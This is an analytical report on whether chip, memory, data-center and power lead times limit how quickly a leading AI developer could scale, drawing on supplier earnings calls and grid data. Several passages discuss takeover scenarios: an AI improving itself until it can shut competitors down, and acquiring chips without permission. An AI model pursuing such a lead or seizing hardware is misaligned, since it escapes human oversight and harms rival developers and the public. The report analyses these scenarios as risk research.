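# Data center, power and chip lead times as limits on how fast a leading AI developer can scale

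## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Developing an advanced AI system takes hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, large buildings to house them, and as much electricity as a city uses. These take from months to several years to obtain. Some scenarios for advanced AI move much faster, with one developer or one AI system pulling so far ahead within days or months that nobody else can catch up or resist. The lead-time argument is that if long delivery times prevent any developer from suddenly multiplying its computing power, a sudden lead has to come from something other than added computing power.

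### Chips, data centers and gigawatts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), designed by Nvidia and others, which performs many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do a narrower range of work, chiefly operations on large grids of numbers, and can do it more efficiently. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor. Without it, a chip would sit idle at times until data arrived, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Advanced packaging is the factory step that joins processor and memory into one chip. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents,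 where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

Training produces a model by having a system learn patterns from huge amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a customer or writing code for the developer's own researchers. The same chips can generally do either job, so a developer can move them from one to the other. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's computing power, or "compute", among safety work, service to customers and advancing the frontier, and chip time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

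The chips sit in data centers, in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is enough power for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center draws. A large site needs gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. At 100 kilowatts a rack, it could power at most ten thousand racks, or 720,000 GPUs, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is on this scale. Epoch AI puts its cost at $32 billion and its computing power at more than 250 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4.

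Developers pay such sums because more computing power has so far produced more capable models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Epoch AI gives a somewhat faster rate for frontier models, about fivefold a year. The resulting gain in capability is harder to quantify, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a rough estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the software running on it, has produced one jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

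Through hardware alone, a developer whose computing power grows fivefold a year would need a little over four years to make one such jump. Software also improves, so in practice the jumps come sooner. To make the jump in a month through hardware alone, the developer would need about a thousand times its present computing power by the end of that month.

### A lead within days or months

The standard terms for this scenario come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead in technology and other assets is large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends heavily on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to vastly beyond all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years,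 and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, the first project will probably finish before any other begins, while in a slow one, several projects are likely to go through it together.

In the moderate case, a short head start may or may not be enough, and Bostrom gives an example in which it is. The takeoff lasts a year, and the leader begins six months before its nearest rival. After nine months the leader's system drives most of its own improvement, and it reaches superintelligence three months later, at month twelve. The rival won't reach its own nine-month mark until month fifteen, so when the leader finishes, the rival's system still depends mainly on outside engineers to improve it, even though the rival is still only six months behind.

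Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a potentially more abrupt version, in which an AI improves itself, uses the improvement to improve itself further, and doesn't level off. He is very unsure how long this would take (his possibilities include both seconds and years), but in one variant a seven-day lead grows large enough for the leading AI to shut its competitors down. He is more definite that the gains come from better use of the computing power the AI already has, or from computing power it can rent or otherwise obtain at short notice, and not from new chip factories.

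His argument relies on compound interest. If an investor can keep reinvesting, a return of a tenth of a percent every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, which is far better than a single 100-fold return at the end of the year. An AI trying to grow quickly would therefore rewrite its code before building factories.

Rapid scaling requires that enough hardware already exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a *hardware overhang* as large quantities of computing hardware that people can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Bostrom thought an overhang likely enough to discuss at length. He suggested that a system that first ran on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. But he also allowed that the first human-level machine might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, and that nobody could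 scale up such a system cheaply. The AI industry of 2026 is much closer to this second case.

In a talk with Carl Shulman, described in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg argued that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing capacity its makers can afford. That leaves little for extra copies, so any explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have accumulated in the meantime, and the explosion can be sudden.

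Frontier AI now runs on some of the most expensive equipment in the world, so the hardware-limited case looks closer to the truth. The fit is imperfect, because a cluster large enough to train a frontier model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once models reach expert level at about today's running costs. So there may be a large overhang inside the developers' own data centers, regardless of how much hardware lies idle elsewhere.

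### The argument in three steps

The *lead time* of a piece of equipment is the time from a firm decision to buy or build it until it works at the intended scale. A developer's *computing stock* is all the AI chips it can use at a given moment, whether owned or rented. Its *pipeline* is the capacity it has ordered or begun to build but not yet received.

1. New hardware arrives more slowly than the scenario unfolds.
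2. Existing hardware cannot change hands fast enough, or in large enough amounts, to make up for this.
3. So a sudden lead must come from better software, or from a different use of hardware that the developer already holds.

Step 1 compares the time it takes to add hardware with the length of the takeoff, and its strength depends on the gap between them. Davidson and colleagues allow many months to print a large stock of newly designed chips and years to build a chip factory, and Epoch AI gives about two years for the construction of Abilene. These figures are precise enough for a takeoff of a week, but not for a much longer one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* draws on the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates 1.5 years at full speed from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive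 task, and a developer could receive a lot of equipment in that time.

Even in a short takeoff, some hardware will arrive because it was already in the pipeline. Step 1 rules out a surge that the developer decides on after its breakthrough, but not an earlier order that happens to arrive at the right time.

Another objection is that AI itself would shorten the delays. Bostrom expected superintelligence to reduce the time it takes to build factories, and Davidson and colleagues say that the lags might shrink as AI advances technology. This is plausible, and it matters for long takeoffs. But in a takeoff of days or weeks, an AI that can rebuild the chip industry at great speed is already far ahead of its rivals, so something else must have given it that lead.

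Step 2 deals with shortcuts: renting chips from cloud companies, buying them from other owners, or using them without permission. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both mention legal and illegal versions. How quickly chips can change hands is an empirical question, but the larger a developer's share already is, the less it can multiply that share this way. A developer with a thousandth of the world's AI chips could in principle grow a thousandfold by taking over all the rest, while one with a tenth could grow at most tenfold. Bostrom also expected investors to bid up the price of existing machines once those machines could run valuable digital workers, though he thought a project that alone had the technology might face little competition for the hardware and pay less.

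If both premises hold, step 3 follows almost by definition. Davidson and colleagues count every improvement that isn't compute as software, including training methods, synthetic data and better ways of using chips while a model runs. With the quantity of hardware fixed, a developer can improve only through software or by moving chips from one job to another. A developer that devotes a quarter of its chips to research can at most quadruple that share, by cutting off its customers and all other uses.

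### Speed, level and the gap between rivals

People who invoke hardware limits often conflate limits on how fast AI capability can grow, how high it can rise, and how far one developer can get ahead of another. Each of these limits can exist without the others.

A cap on *speed* comes from delay. Hardware delays are the obvious example, but software has delays too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a simple model to show how such a delay limits speed. Let *R* be the strength of the feedback from better AI to further AI research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Let *τ* be the time it takes for an improvement to become available as a better research tool. When *R* is above 1, a small gain in capability grows at a rate that can approach but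 never exceed ln *R* / *τ*. This means the gain multiplies by at most *R* in each development cycle, however much money and effort go into the research. The formula doesn't limit the final level of capability, so growth can still go very far given time.

Lead times don't cap the *level* of capability a developer can reach, because late chips still arrive. Such a cap comes from running out of possible improvements. Lead times do fix the hardware for the length of the scenario, so the ceiling in that period depends on how much software can improve on the same chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about thirteen factors of ten before reaching effective physical limits. That would be equivalent to about four jumps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 if the past relation between effective compute and capability continues. The estimate is speculative and that relation may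 well not continue, but the estimate would have to be far too high before fixed hardware implied a low ceiling.

Whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between rivals, and limits on speed can leave that gap unchanged. Suppose two developers hold 200,000 and 100,000 chips, and neither can add any for six months. The ratio stays at two to one. If the larger developer then finds a method that makes each chip ten times as productive, and keeps it secret, its advantage grows to twenty to one. The smaller developer can't catch up by buying chips, because it faces the same delays. If the method leaks in the first week, the ratio returns to two to one. Chan and colleagues worry about the case where it doesn't leak, and where a state turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

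If its premises hold, the lead-time argument changes the takeover scenario but does not by itself refute it. It counts strongly against a scenario in which a developer has a breakthrough in March and ten times the chips in April. It counts much less against Yudkowsky's scenario, which relied on existing hardware from the start. Step 2 removes the option of quickly renting more hardware but leaves the option of better code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* goes further, arguing that if software progress alone can sustain an explosion, hardware constraints are irrelevant to whether AI becomes extremely powerful very quickly.

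Whether software can do that is a separate dispute. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind such scenarios lack support, which is a direct objection to the software story. A two-year wait for a building could affect that story only indirectly. Researchers need chips to test new software ideas, so a fixed stock of computing hardware might slow the search for better software. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

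## Chip supply: fabrication, packaging, memory and allocation

A developer that wants more AI chips usually buys them from Nvidia or rents them from a cloud company. Nvidia designs its chips but pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs, which Google designs with help from the chip designer Broadcom. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. A developer's wait therefore depends mostly on how much TSMC and its suppliers can produce, and on who ordered first.

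### From order to installed server

A chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which TSMC builds many copies of the same circuit in layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print tiny patterns with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC then cuts up the wafer and packages the processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Its main packaging method, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a densely wired base.

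The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They can make it while TSMC makes the processors, but a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers can hold up memory as well as processors. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei listed the bottom layer of HBM stacks among the products that use the 3-nanometer process, one of the company's most advanced.

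Server makers mount the finished packages on boards with ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking chips, and fit the boards into racks. Many of these other chips also come from TSMC's advanced lines. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to keep CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips in balance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

The whole sequence, from wafer fabrication to server delivery, takes about half a year if suppliers have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that an order for tens of thousands of GPUs takes tens of weeks, and cites a Meta supercomputer that took six months to expand by 10,000 GPUs. Wafer fabrication probably accounts for about half of this time. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2026. That figure includes materials and finished goods as well as unfinished wafers, so it is only a rough guide, but it is consistent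 with a production time of around three months. Packaging, testing, server assembly and shipping would take the other three months.

In 2026 suppliers have no spare capacity, and a new customer may wait much longer for production to start than production itself takes. TSMC's Wei said in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

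A developer can't quickly avoid the wait for chips by designing its own. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a customer needs two or three years to design a chip that makes full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years to increase production. Changing manufacturers means repeating much of this process.

### Refitting a plant and building a new one

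TSMC can add capacity by fitting new machines into an existing plant or by building another plant. Epoch AI estimates that a major refit takes about two years. The machines, largely from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC spends the rest of the time installing them and raising the share of chips that work. Converting machines TSMC already owns should be quicker because they don't have to be delivered, and the company is converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work in Taiwan. But this reduces capacity for 5-nanometer chips, which still brought in 28% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

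Epoch AI estimates that a new plant takes four to five years, including permits and other preparation. TSMC says building one takes two to three years and raising output takes one to two more, or three to five in total. These figures assume that the manufacturing process already exists. In July, Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume.

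TSMC's own schedule gives a more detailed picture. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, reports these dates for its additional 3-nanometer plants:

| Plant | Position in October 2026 | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (first addition) | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Building complete, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
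| Tainan, Taiwan (second addition) | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | On schedule | 2028 |

TSMC had finished the Arizona building by January 2026, and volume production will start about a year and a half later. Even a developer with an empty chip plant ready would therefore face most of the delay of a refit.

The second Tainan addition is faster than TSMC's usual figures suggest, with only 15 to 20 months between the announcement and volume production. TSMC already has plants in Tainan and may have started preparing before the announcement, so the full lead time for a new site is probably longer. Volume production can also begin before a plant reaches full output. SK hynix had begun operating a new memory plant, M15X, by October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The plant will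 reach full capacity only at the end of 2026, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, a Korean report on the company's latest earnings call.

Existing plants have some flexibility. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026. By October it had raised the forecast to 44%, without increasing its capital budget that month, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is about 11% more revenue than it first forecast. Part of the increase may reflect higher prices or a more expensive mix of chips, so the gain in output could be smaller. The extra output also took most of the year to appear, and many customers were competing for it.

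Larger increases depend on investment that TSMC has already begun. It spent $40.9 billion on plants and equipment in 2025 and has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. It has nearly 20 plants under construction. Zhang reports that TSMC expects capacity for its newest process family, 2-nanometer, to more than double in 2027. That is very fast growth for a manufacturer, but a developer that decides today to buy more chips can do little to increase the 2027 total.

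The supply of chipmaking machines may also limit later growth. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. After installation and ramp-up, the extra machines might not add many chips until 2029. TSMC said in July that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October its finance chief described machine supply as tight.

Manufacturers could have built more plants earlier, but an empty chip plant is very expensive. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and couldn't keep it about 80% busy. That sounds exaggerated for such a profitable company, but TSMC does have good reason not to build ahead of demand. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand would last,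 and that careless investment would be a disaster.

Kwon and Park report that SK hynix is bringing forward construction of its new plants but will open the clean rooms, the dust-free halls where production takes place, in stages. It will install machines as demand requires. Later expansions should take less time because the buildings will already be there.

### How suppliers decide who gets chips

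TSMC's pricing makes it harder than in many markets for a late buyer to move up the queue by paying more. Wei said in July that the company doesn't suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, since its customers couldn't survive it. A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay has to ration what it sells. TSMC plans that rationing early, and now begins working with customers at least two to three years before it needs the capacity.

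TSMC told investors in April that it doesn't "play favorites" among customers, but their access can still be unequal. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, citing supply-chain sources, reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging in September. If large customers commit early to large volumes, they will get most of the output without any favoritism. Customers with smaller shares can still gain capacity. Amazon's cloud business increased the number of AI chip designs it was sending to TSMC, and its chip unit, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometer capacity.

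TSMC also checks its customers' requests against other evidence. Wei said that every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but that all the truths together are "not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, and each will order enough chips for it. TSMC therefore speaks to the cloud providers that will use the chips, and checks their buildings and racks to make sure the chips won't sit in storage. By October it had sent its own staff to look at construction and power supplies at American data centers.

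This is a serious obstacle for a developer with a sudden breakthrough, which might have plenty of money but would also need a chip design suited to the manufacturing process, a credible forecast from years earlier, and somewhere to put the chips. Buying from Nvidia solves the design problem but not the shortage, because Nvidia has to divide its share of TSMC's output among its customers. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply can therefore matter as much as TSMC's.

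Memory suppliers use more formal contracts. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's October call, says that the agreements usually run for five years. They set a price range and require deposits so that customers buy what they have reserved. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees this as a move away from the memory industry's usual boom-and-bust cycle.

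A latecomer could still get chips. SK hynix hasn't yet signed long-term agreements for the rest of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, although it says customers are negotiating for it. A supplier could also favor one customer at another's expense. For example, Nvidia could send next month's racks to a different buyer, if its contracts allow, without any extra chips being made. The buyer would have to persuade Nvidia to disappoint powerful customers that it will need in later years. Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But a very large payment or a government order might be enough. Physical lead times would limit the size of such a surge but can't rule it out.

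### The memory shortage

Memory was already scarce before 2026. SK hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). By then it had also settled its 2026 HBM supply with its main customers. Ordinary memory was running short too, because manufacturers were prioritizing HBM. SK hynix described its 2026 output of HBM, DRAM (a computer's working memory) and NAND (the flash memory that stores files) as virtually sold out.

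At that point the company expected HBM supply to remain tight even in 2027. A year later, it expected the memory shortage to last until 2030, as Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reports. It had agreed volumes and prices for its 2027 HBM, according to Kwon and Park. It also described its DRAM and HBM output through 2029 as effectively sold out, but it was counting purchases still under negotiation as well as signed contracts.

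SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won, or nearly $80 billion, for the third quarter of 2026. That was more than four times the figure for a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80%. A memory maker can't expand its factories fourfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products. If the company had sold 25% more memory, for example, its average revenue per unit would have risen about 3.4-fold.

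New plants will bring only gradual relief. SK hynix plans to invest much more in 2027, when it expects its first Yongin plant to start production. But it warned investors that more plants won't automatically increase supply, since HBM is harder to make and uses more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory. Heim points to a shortage of clean rooms and says the few companies able to build them are fully booked.

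Buyers have responded to the memory shortage by using less memory in each chip. Dong reports that some large customers, rumored to include Nvidia, are moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8, so the same number of layers can supply more AI chips. SK hynix says denser layers can make up for much of the lost capacity. A memory shortage therefore reduces AI chip output less than proportionally, though the resulting chips may be less capable.

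SK hynix also told investors that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. This probably overstates the shortage, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and they may be making the same requests to Samsung and Micron. The company benefits, too, when customers believe they must sign early. Still, customers have put down deposits and redesigned products around scarce memory, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily buy more elsewhere.

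### Whether chips are scarcer than power

Many people in the industry say that chips, rather than electricity, now limit the growth of AI computing. When an analyst asked about power in January, Wei said he had put the same question to a cloud provider, which told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should solve that before paying attention to anything else. His own inquiries into turbines, racks and cooling systems had found no serious problem. In October, TSMC's inspections of American data centers also produced good reports.

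For 2027, SK hynix forecasts that the electric capacity secured by large cloud companies will more than double, while the DRAM market will grow by only about a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because HBM can grow faster than the overall market by taking a larger share of DRAM production. But a company with twice the power and only slightly more memory would have trouble filling its data centers.

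This view may be wrong or too broad. The evidence for it comes mainly from chip suppliers and from customers who want more chips, and a cloud company would naturally tell TSMC that TSMC is the bottleneck. Power that a company has secured on paper may also arrive late. On TSMC's July call, an analyst raised the concern that finished chips would have to wait for delayed data centers, and TSMC evidently takes the risk seriously enough to send inspectors. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives data and energy, rather than chips, as examples of bottlenecks that might slow AI progress before 2030.

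The cloud provider that named silicon as its constraint had also told Wei that it began planning its power supply five or six years earlier. If so, that early start explains why electricity wasn't holding it back in 2026. Chips and memory seem to be the tighter constraint for large companies that have already arranged their power, but a developer that began looking for both chips and power today might well wait longer for the power.

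### How fast the world's AI computing capacity grows

Despite these shortages, global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). The 90% confidence interval is 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the cumulative total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

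Growth has since slowed. An update of October 29, 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Much of the difference is probably because the earlier estimate included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Sales may also have dipped between chip generations, since Nvidia's accounts to July did not yet include any sales of its new Rubin chips.

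A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises. Suppose the developer's computing power grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Its share then doubles every year, so a developer that starts with a tenth of the world's capacity would need all of it in a little over three years. If its share stayed constant instead, its computing power would take about two and a half years to grow tenfold and about five years to grow a hundredfold.

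These growth rates also limit what a developer could gain by taking other customers' deliveries. At 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock grows by about 8% a month. If a developer with a tenth of that stock received every AI chip delivered worldwide for a month, its computing power would rise by about 80%. After three months, it would have about three and a half times what it started with, if it had enough buildings and electricity to run the chips.

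## Electric power: grid connections, turbines and on-site generation

A developer that obtained that many chips would also have to power them, and in most of the United States a large new grid connection takes years. The usual measure is *time to power*, the time from the developer's first request for electricity until the utility can deliver it to the site. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts the national average at about four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Building the shell of a data center takes only 18 to 24 months in most US markets, so a developer that requests power and starts construction at the same time could wait two years or more for grid power after finishing the shell.

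### From request to energization

The developer first asks the local utility or regional grid operator for a certain number of megawatts at a particular site. The request enters an *interconnection queue*, the waiting list of large users or power plants seeking approval to connect. Most queues have traditionally been first come, first served, so developers have rushed to apply early, sometimes for projects they may never build.

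Engineers then study what the new load would do to the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The operator takes the power that lines and substations can safely carry, subtracts what it has already promised to other customers, and compares the remainder with the data center's demand at the annual peak. This method doesn't consider whether the data center could use less power during those few hours, so the operator may turn away a customer that the grid could supply on all but a handful of days a year.

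If the grid lacks capacity, the utility has to plan upgrades, such as a new substation or transmission line, get approval from regulators, and settle who pays. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that utilities now ask developers for more money so they aren't left with the bill if a data center never opens. The utility also has to buy transformers and other equipment and build the lines. Song and colleagues estimate that the whole grid-side process takes 5 to 10 years, compared with 18 to 36 months to build the data center.

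The last step is energization, when the utility and the developer test the connection and switch it on. The data center has to meet the grid operator's technical rules. Some operators require it to stay connected through brief grid disturbances, and some limit how quickly its demand can change. That limit is hard to meet during AI training because thousands of chips start and stop work together. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) note in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a single server's demand can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, in step with all the others. Problems found during testing can add further delay.

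### Waits by region and the rules of 2026

The wait depends heavily on where the developer builds. Song and colleagues compare the time from planning to connection in the main data center regions, along with the capacity that already operates there and the capacity that developers plan to add:

| Region | Lead time (years) | Operating (GW) | Planned (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 7 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
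| Atlanta | 5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Tokyo | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| London | 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Lovely also gives a seven-year wait for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, which is about a tenth of the power a site like Abilene needs. Moving abroad doesn't help much, because Mumbai is the only foreign city in the table that is quicker than Dallas, and a one-gigawatt campus there would more than double the city's data center capacity.

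Many of the waiting times quoted in this debate are for power plants, which wait in a separate queue from data centers. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov reports a median of five years for US power projects that began operating in 2025. These figures matter for data centers because new demand eventually needs new plants, but they are only a rough guide to how long a data center will wait.

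The length of a queue is also a poor predictor of how much anyone will build. Lovely reports that requests from large users in Texas had reached about 410 gigawatts by April 2026. That is more than half of peak US electricity demand. Many of these projects can't be serious, but engineers still have to spend time on them.

Two American grid operators changed or proposed to change their rules in 2026. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, moved to a "first-ready, first-served" system that gives priority to projects more likely to go ahead. It also screens for duplicate applications, penalizes delayed projects, makes data centers pay part of the cost of grid upgrades, and favors applicants that bring their own power.

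In January, PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, published plans for two faster ways to connect to the grid. One is for customers that bring new generation with them. The other, called "Connect and Manage", would let large customers connect before grid upgrades are complete if they accept that PJM may cut their power when supplies are short.

A leading AI developer should do well under these rules because it can afford land, deposits and generators, so it can look "ready" sooner than a speculative applicant. But a better place in the queue doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer, and the Texas rules are too new to have had much effect on reported waiting times. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60% of US data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules companies hope for.

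### Transformers, circuit breakers and gas turbines

A large data center needs several large transformers to lower the voltage of the power it draws from transmission lines. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver them, according to Lovely. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency (IEA), which found that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut the current when there is a fault, often have multi-year backlogs too, according to Newkirk and colleagues. So does the special steel used in transformer cores, and that backlog limits how quickly transformer makers can expand.

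Manufacturers are increasing output, but more slowly than the AI industry is growing. GE Vernova (2026), a large American maker of power equipment, told investors in July that it shipped about 9,000 units of one common type of switchgear in 2025 and planned to ship 10,500 in 2026. Switchgear, which includes breakers, controls and protects electrical circuits. The planned increase is about 17%, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

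Gas turbines have the longest waits. These machines burn natural gas to drive a generator, and utilities want them for ordinary power plants as well as for data centers. GE Vernova's contracts have grown far faster than its output, as its own reports show:

| Quarter | New turbine contracts (GW) | Total under contract at end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 12 | 62 |
| Q4 2025 | 18 by December 9 | 83 |
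| Q1 2026 | 21 | 100 |
| Q2 2026 | 20 | 116 |
| Q3 2026 | about 11 | not given |

The 2025 contract figures come from GE Vernova (2025), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its April call (GE Vernova (2026)). The company signed contracts for only 8 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2025 and 9 in the second. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the third-quarter results, gives 52 gigawatts for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about 11 for the third quarter. New contracts may therefore be slowing, although the company still expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year.

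In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines and signed contracts for 20. That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem because shipments were still rising. In January the company expected to ship gigawatts in the "high teens" during 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026), and by July it had reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts. Even at that rate, the 116 gigawatts under contract would take almost six years to build.

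GE Vernova plans to raise turbine output to 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030, which would fill the same contracts by about the end of 2030. It expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its production through 2030 and more than half of its 2031 production.

Siemens Energy, its German competitor, is in a similar position. S&P Global reports that it had a backlog of about 60 gigawatts and no free production capacity until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. It expected its total commitments, including reservations, to be 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2026.

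More than half of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts consisted of reservations for future production that customers had not yet turned into orders. Some of these customers may drop out, and a developer with enough money could try to buy another customer's place. Only about 20% of the total was for data centers, and the rest was mainly for traditional buyers such as utilities. One developer could therefore still increase its share of turbines, even though total supply, as with chips, is nearly fixed for several years.

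New suppliers may also help. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market and that Mitsubishi Power and the two larger manufacturers are expanding. But the shortage continues even though high prices have had time to attract new supply. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

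### Ways around the queue

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate power at the data center itself. Large gas turbines don't save much time, because the developer joins the same waiting list as the utilities. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new turbines across models. In their own calculations, they use the fastest delivery a manufacturer has quoted, three years, and estimate that a finished plant would take about four years.

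Smaller turbines can be quicker to deploy. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, are easier to move and install, and companies can rent them, as xAI did when it used mobile turbines to start its Memphis data center. But the rental fleet is limited, and new units are scarce. GE Vernova shipped 16 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026 and took orders for 61.

They are also expensive to run. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that electricity from a small 10-to-20-megawatt aeroderivative plant costs 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, around five times the grid price they use for Houston. The developer also needs a gas pipeline and air pollution permits, and local residents may object.

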